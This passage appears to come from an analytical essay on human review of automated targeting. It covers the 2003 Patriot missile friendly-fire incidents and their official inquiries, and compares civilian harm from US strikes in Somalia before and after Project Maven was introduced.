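People were making brief checks on targeting systems, with little evidence to go on, before modern AI. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

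The Patriot's software followed set rules instead of learning from data, but the crew's position resembled that of many people who now review AI outputs. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed the aircraft as an incoming missile, and it did not answer their electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited access to information about the wider airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

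The board also criticised the classification rules, which covered many kinds of radar-homing missile found around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. In effect, the designers had set a cautious threshold for missiles, which made friendly aircraft more likely to cross it. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An enforced delay might therefore have saved the aircraft, though it could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real.

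A US Defense Science Board task force later compared about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At 4,000 to one, if a system recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, four out of five warnings would still be false. The task force found that operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

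The crews could have refused to fire, but they had little reason to think the system was wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's response, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. These inquiries are stronger evidence than the accounts of Minab because official bodies published findings. However, they examined only failures, and the same task force judged that the Patriot had performed well against the missiles it was deployed to stop.

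### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Counting harm across many strikes avoids studying only known failures. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis, compares alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven reportedly arrived at a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

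| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from a higher toll per strike, which a few unusually deadly strikes could explain. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. If the fractions mean about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

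The rules had also changed earlier in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The designation removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and this alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed by finding more targets. This is a reasonable concern because Kraus reported that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong, but analysts may have discarded the wrong detections before anyone fired.

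In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish the software's role across enough cases. If the Pentagon released that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement.

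During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn*, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says that he and two friends were on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody established before the attack who was in it.

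Military inquiries can also miss failures when they define failure only as a breach of procedure. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged both deaths but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. When a strike kills civilians even though personnel followed procedures, investigators also need to ask whether the procedures set the right threshold.
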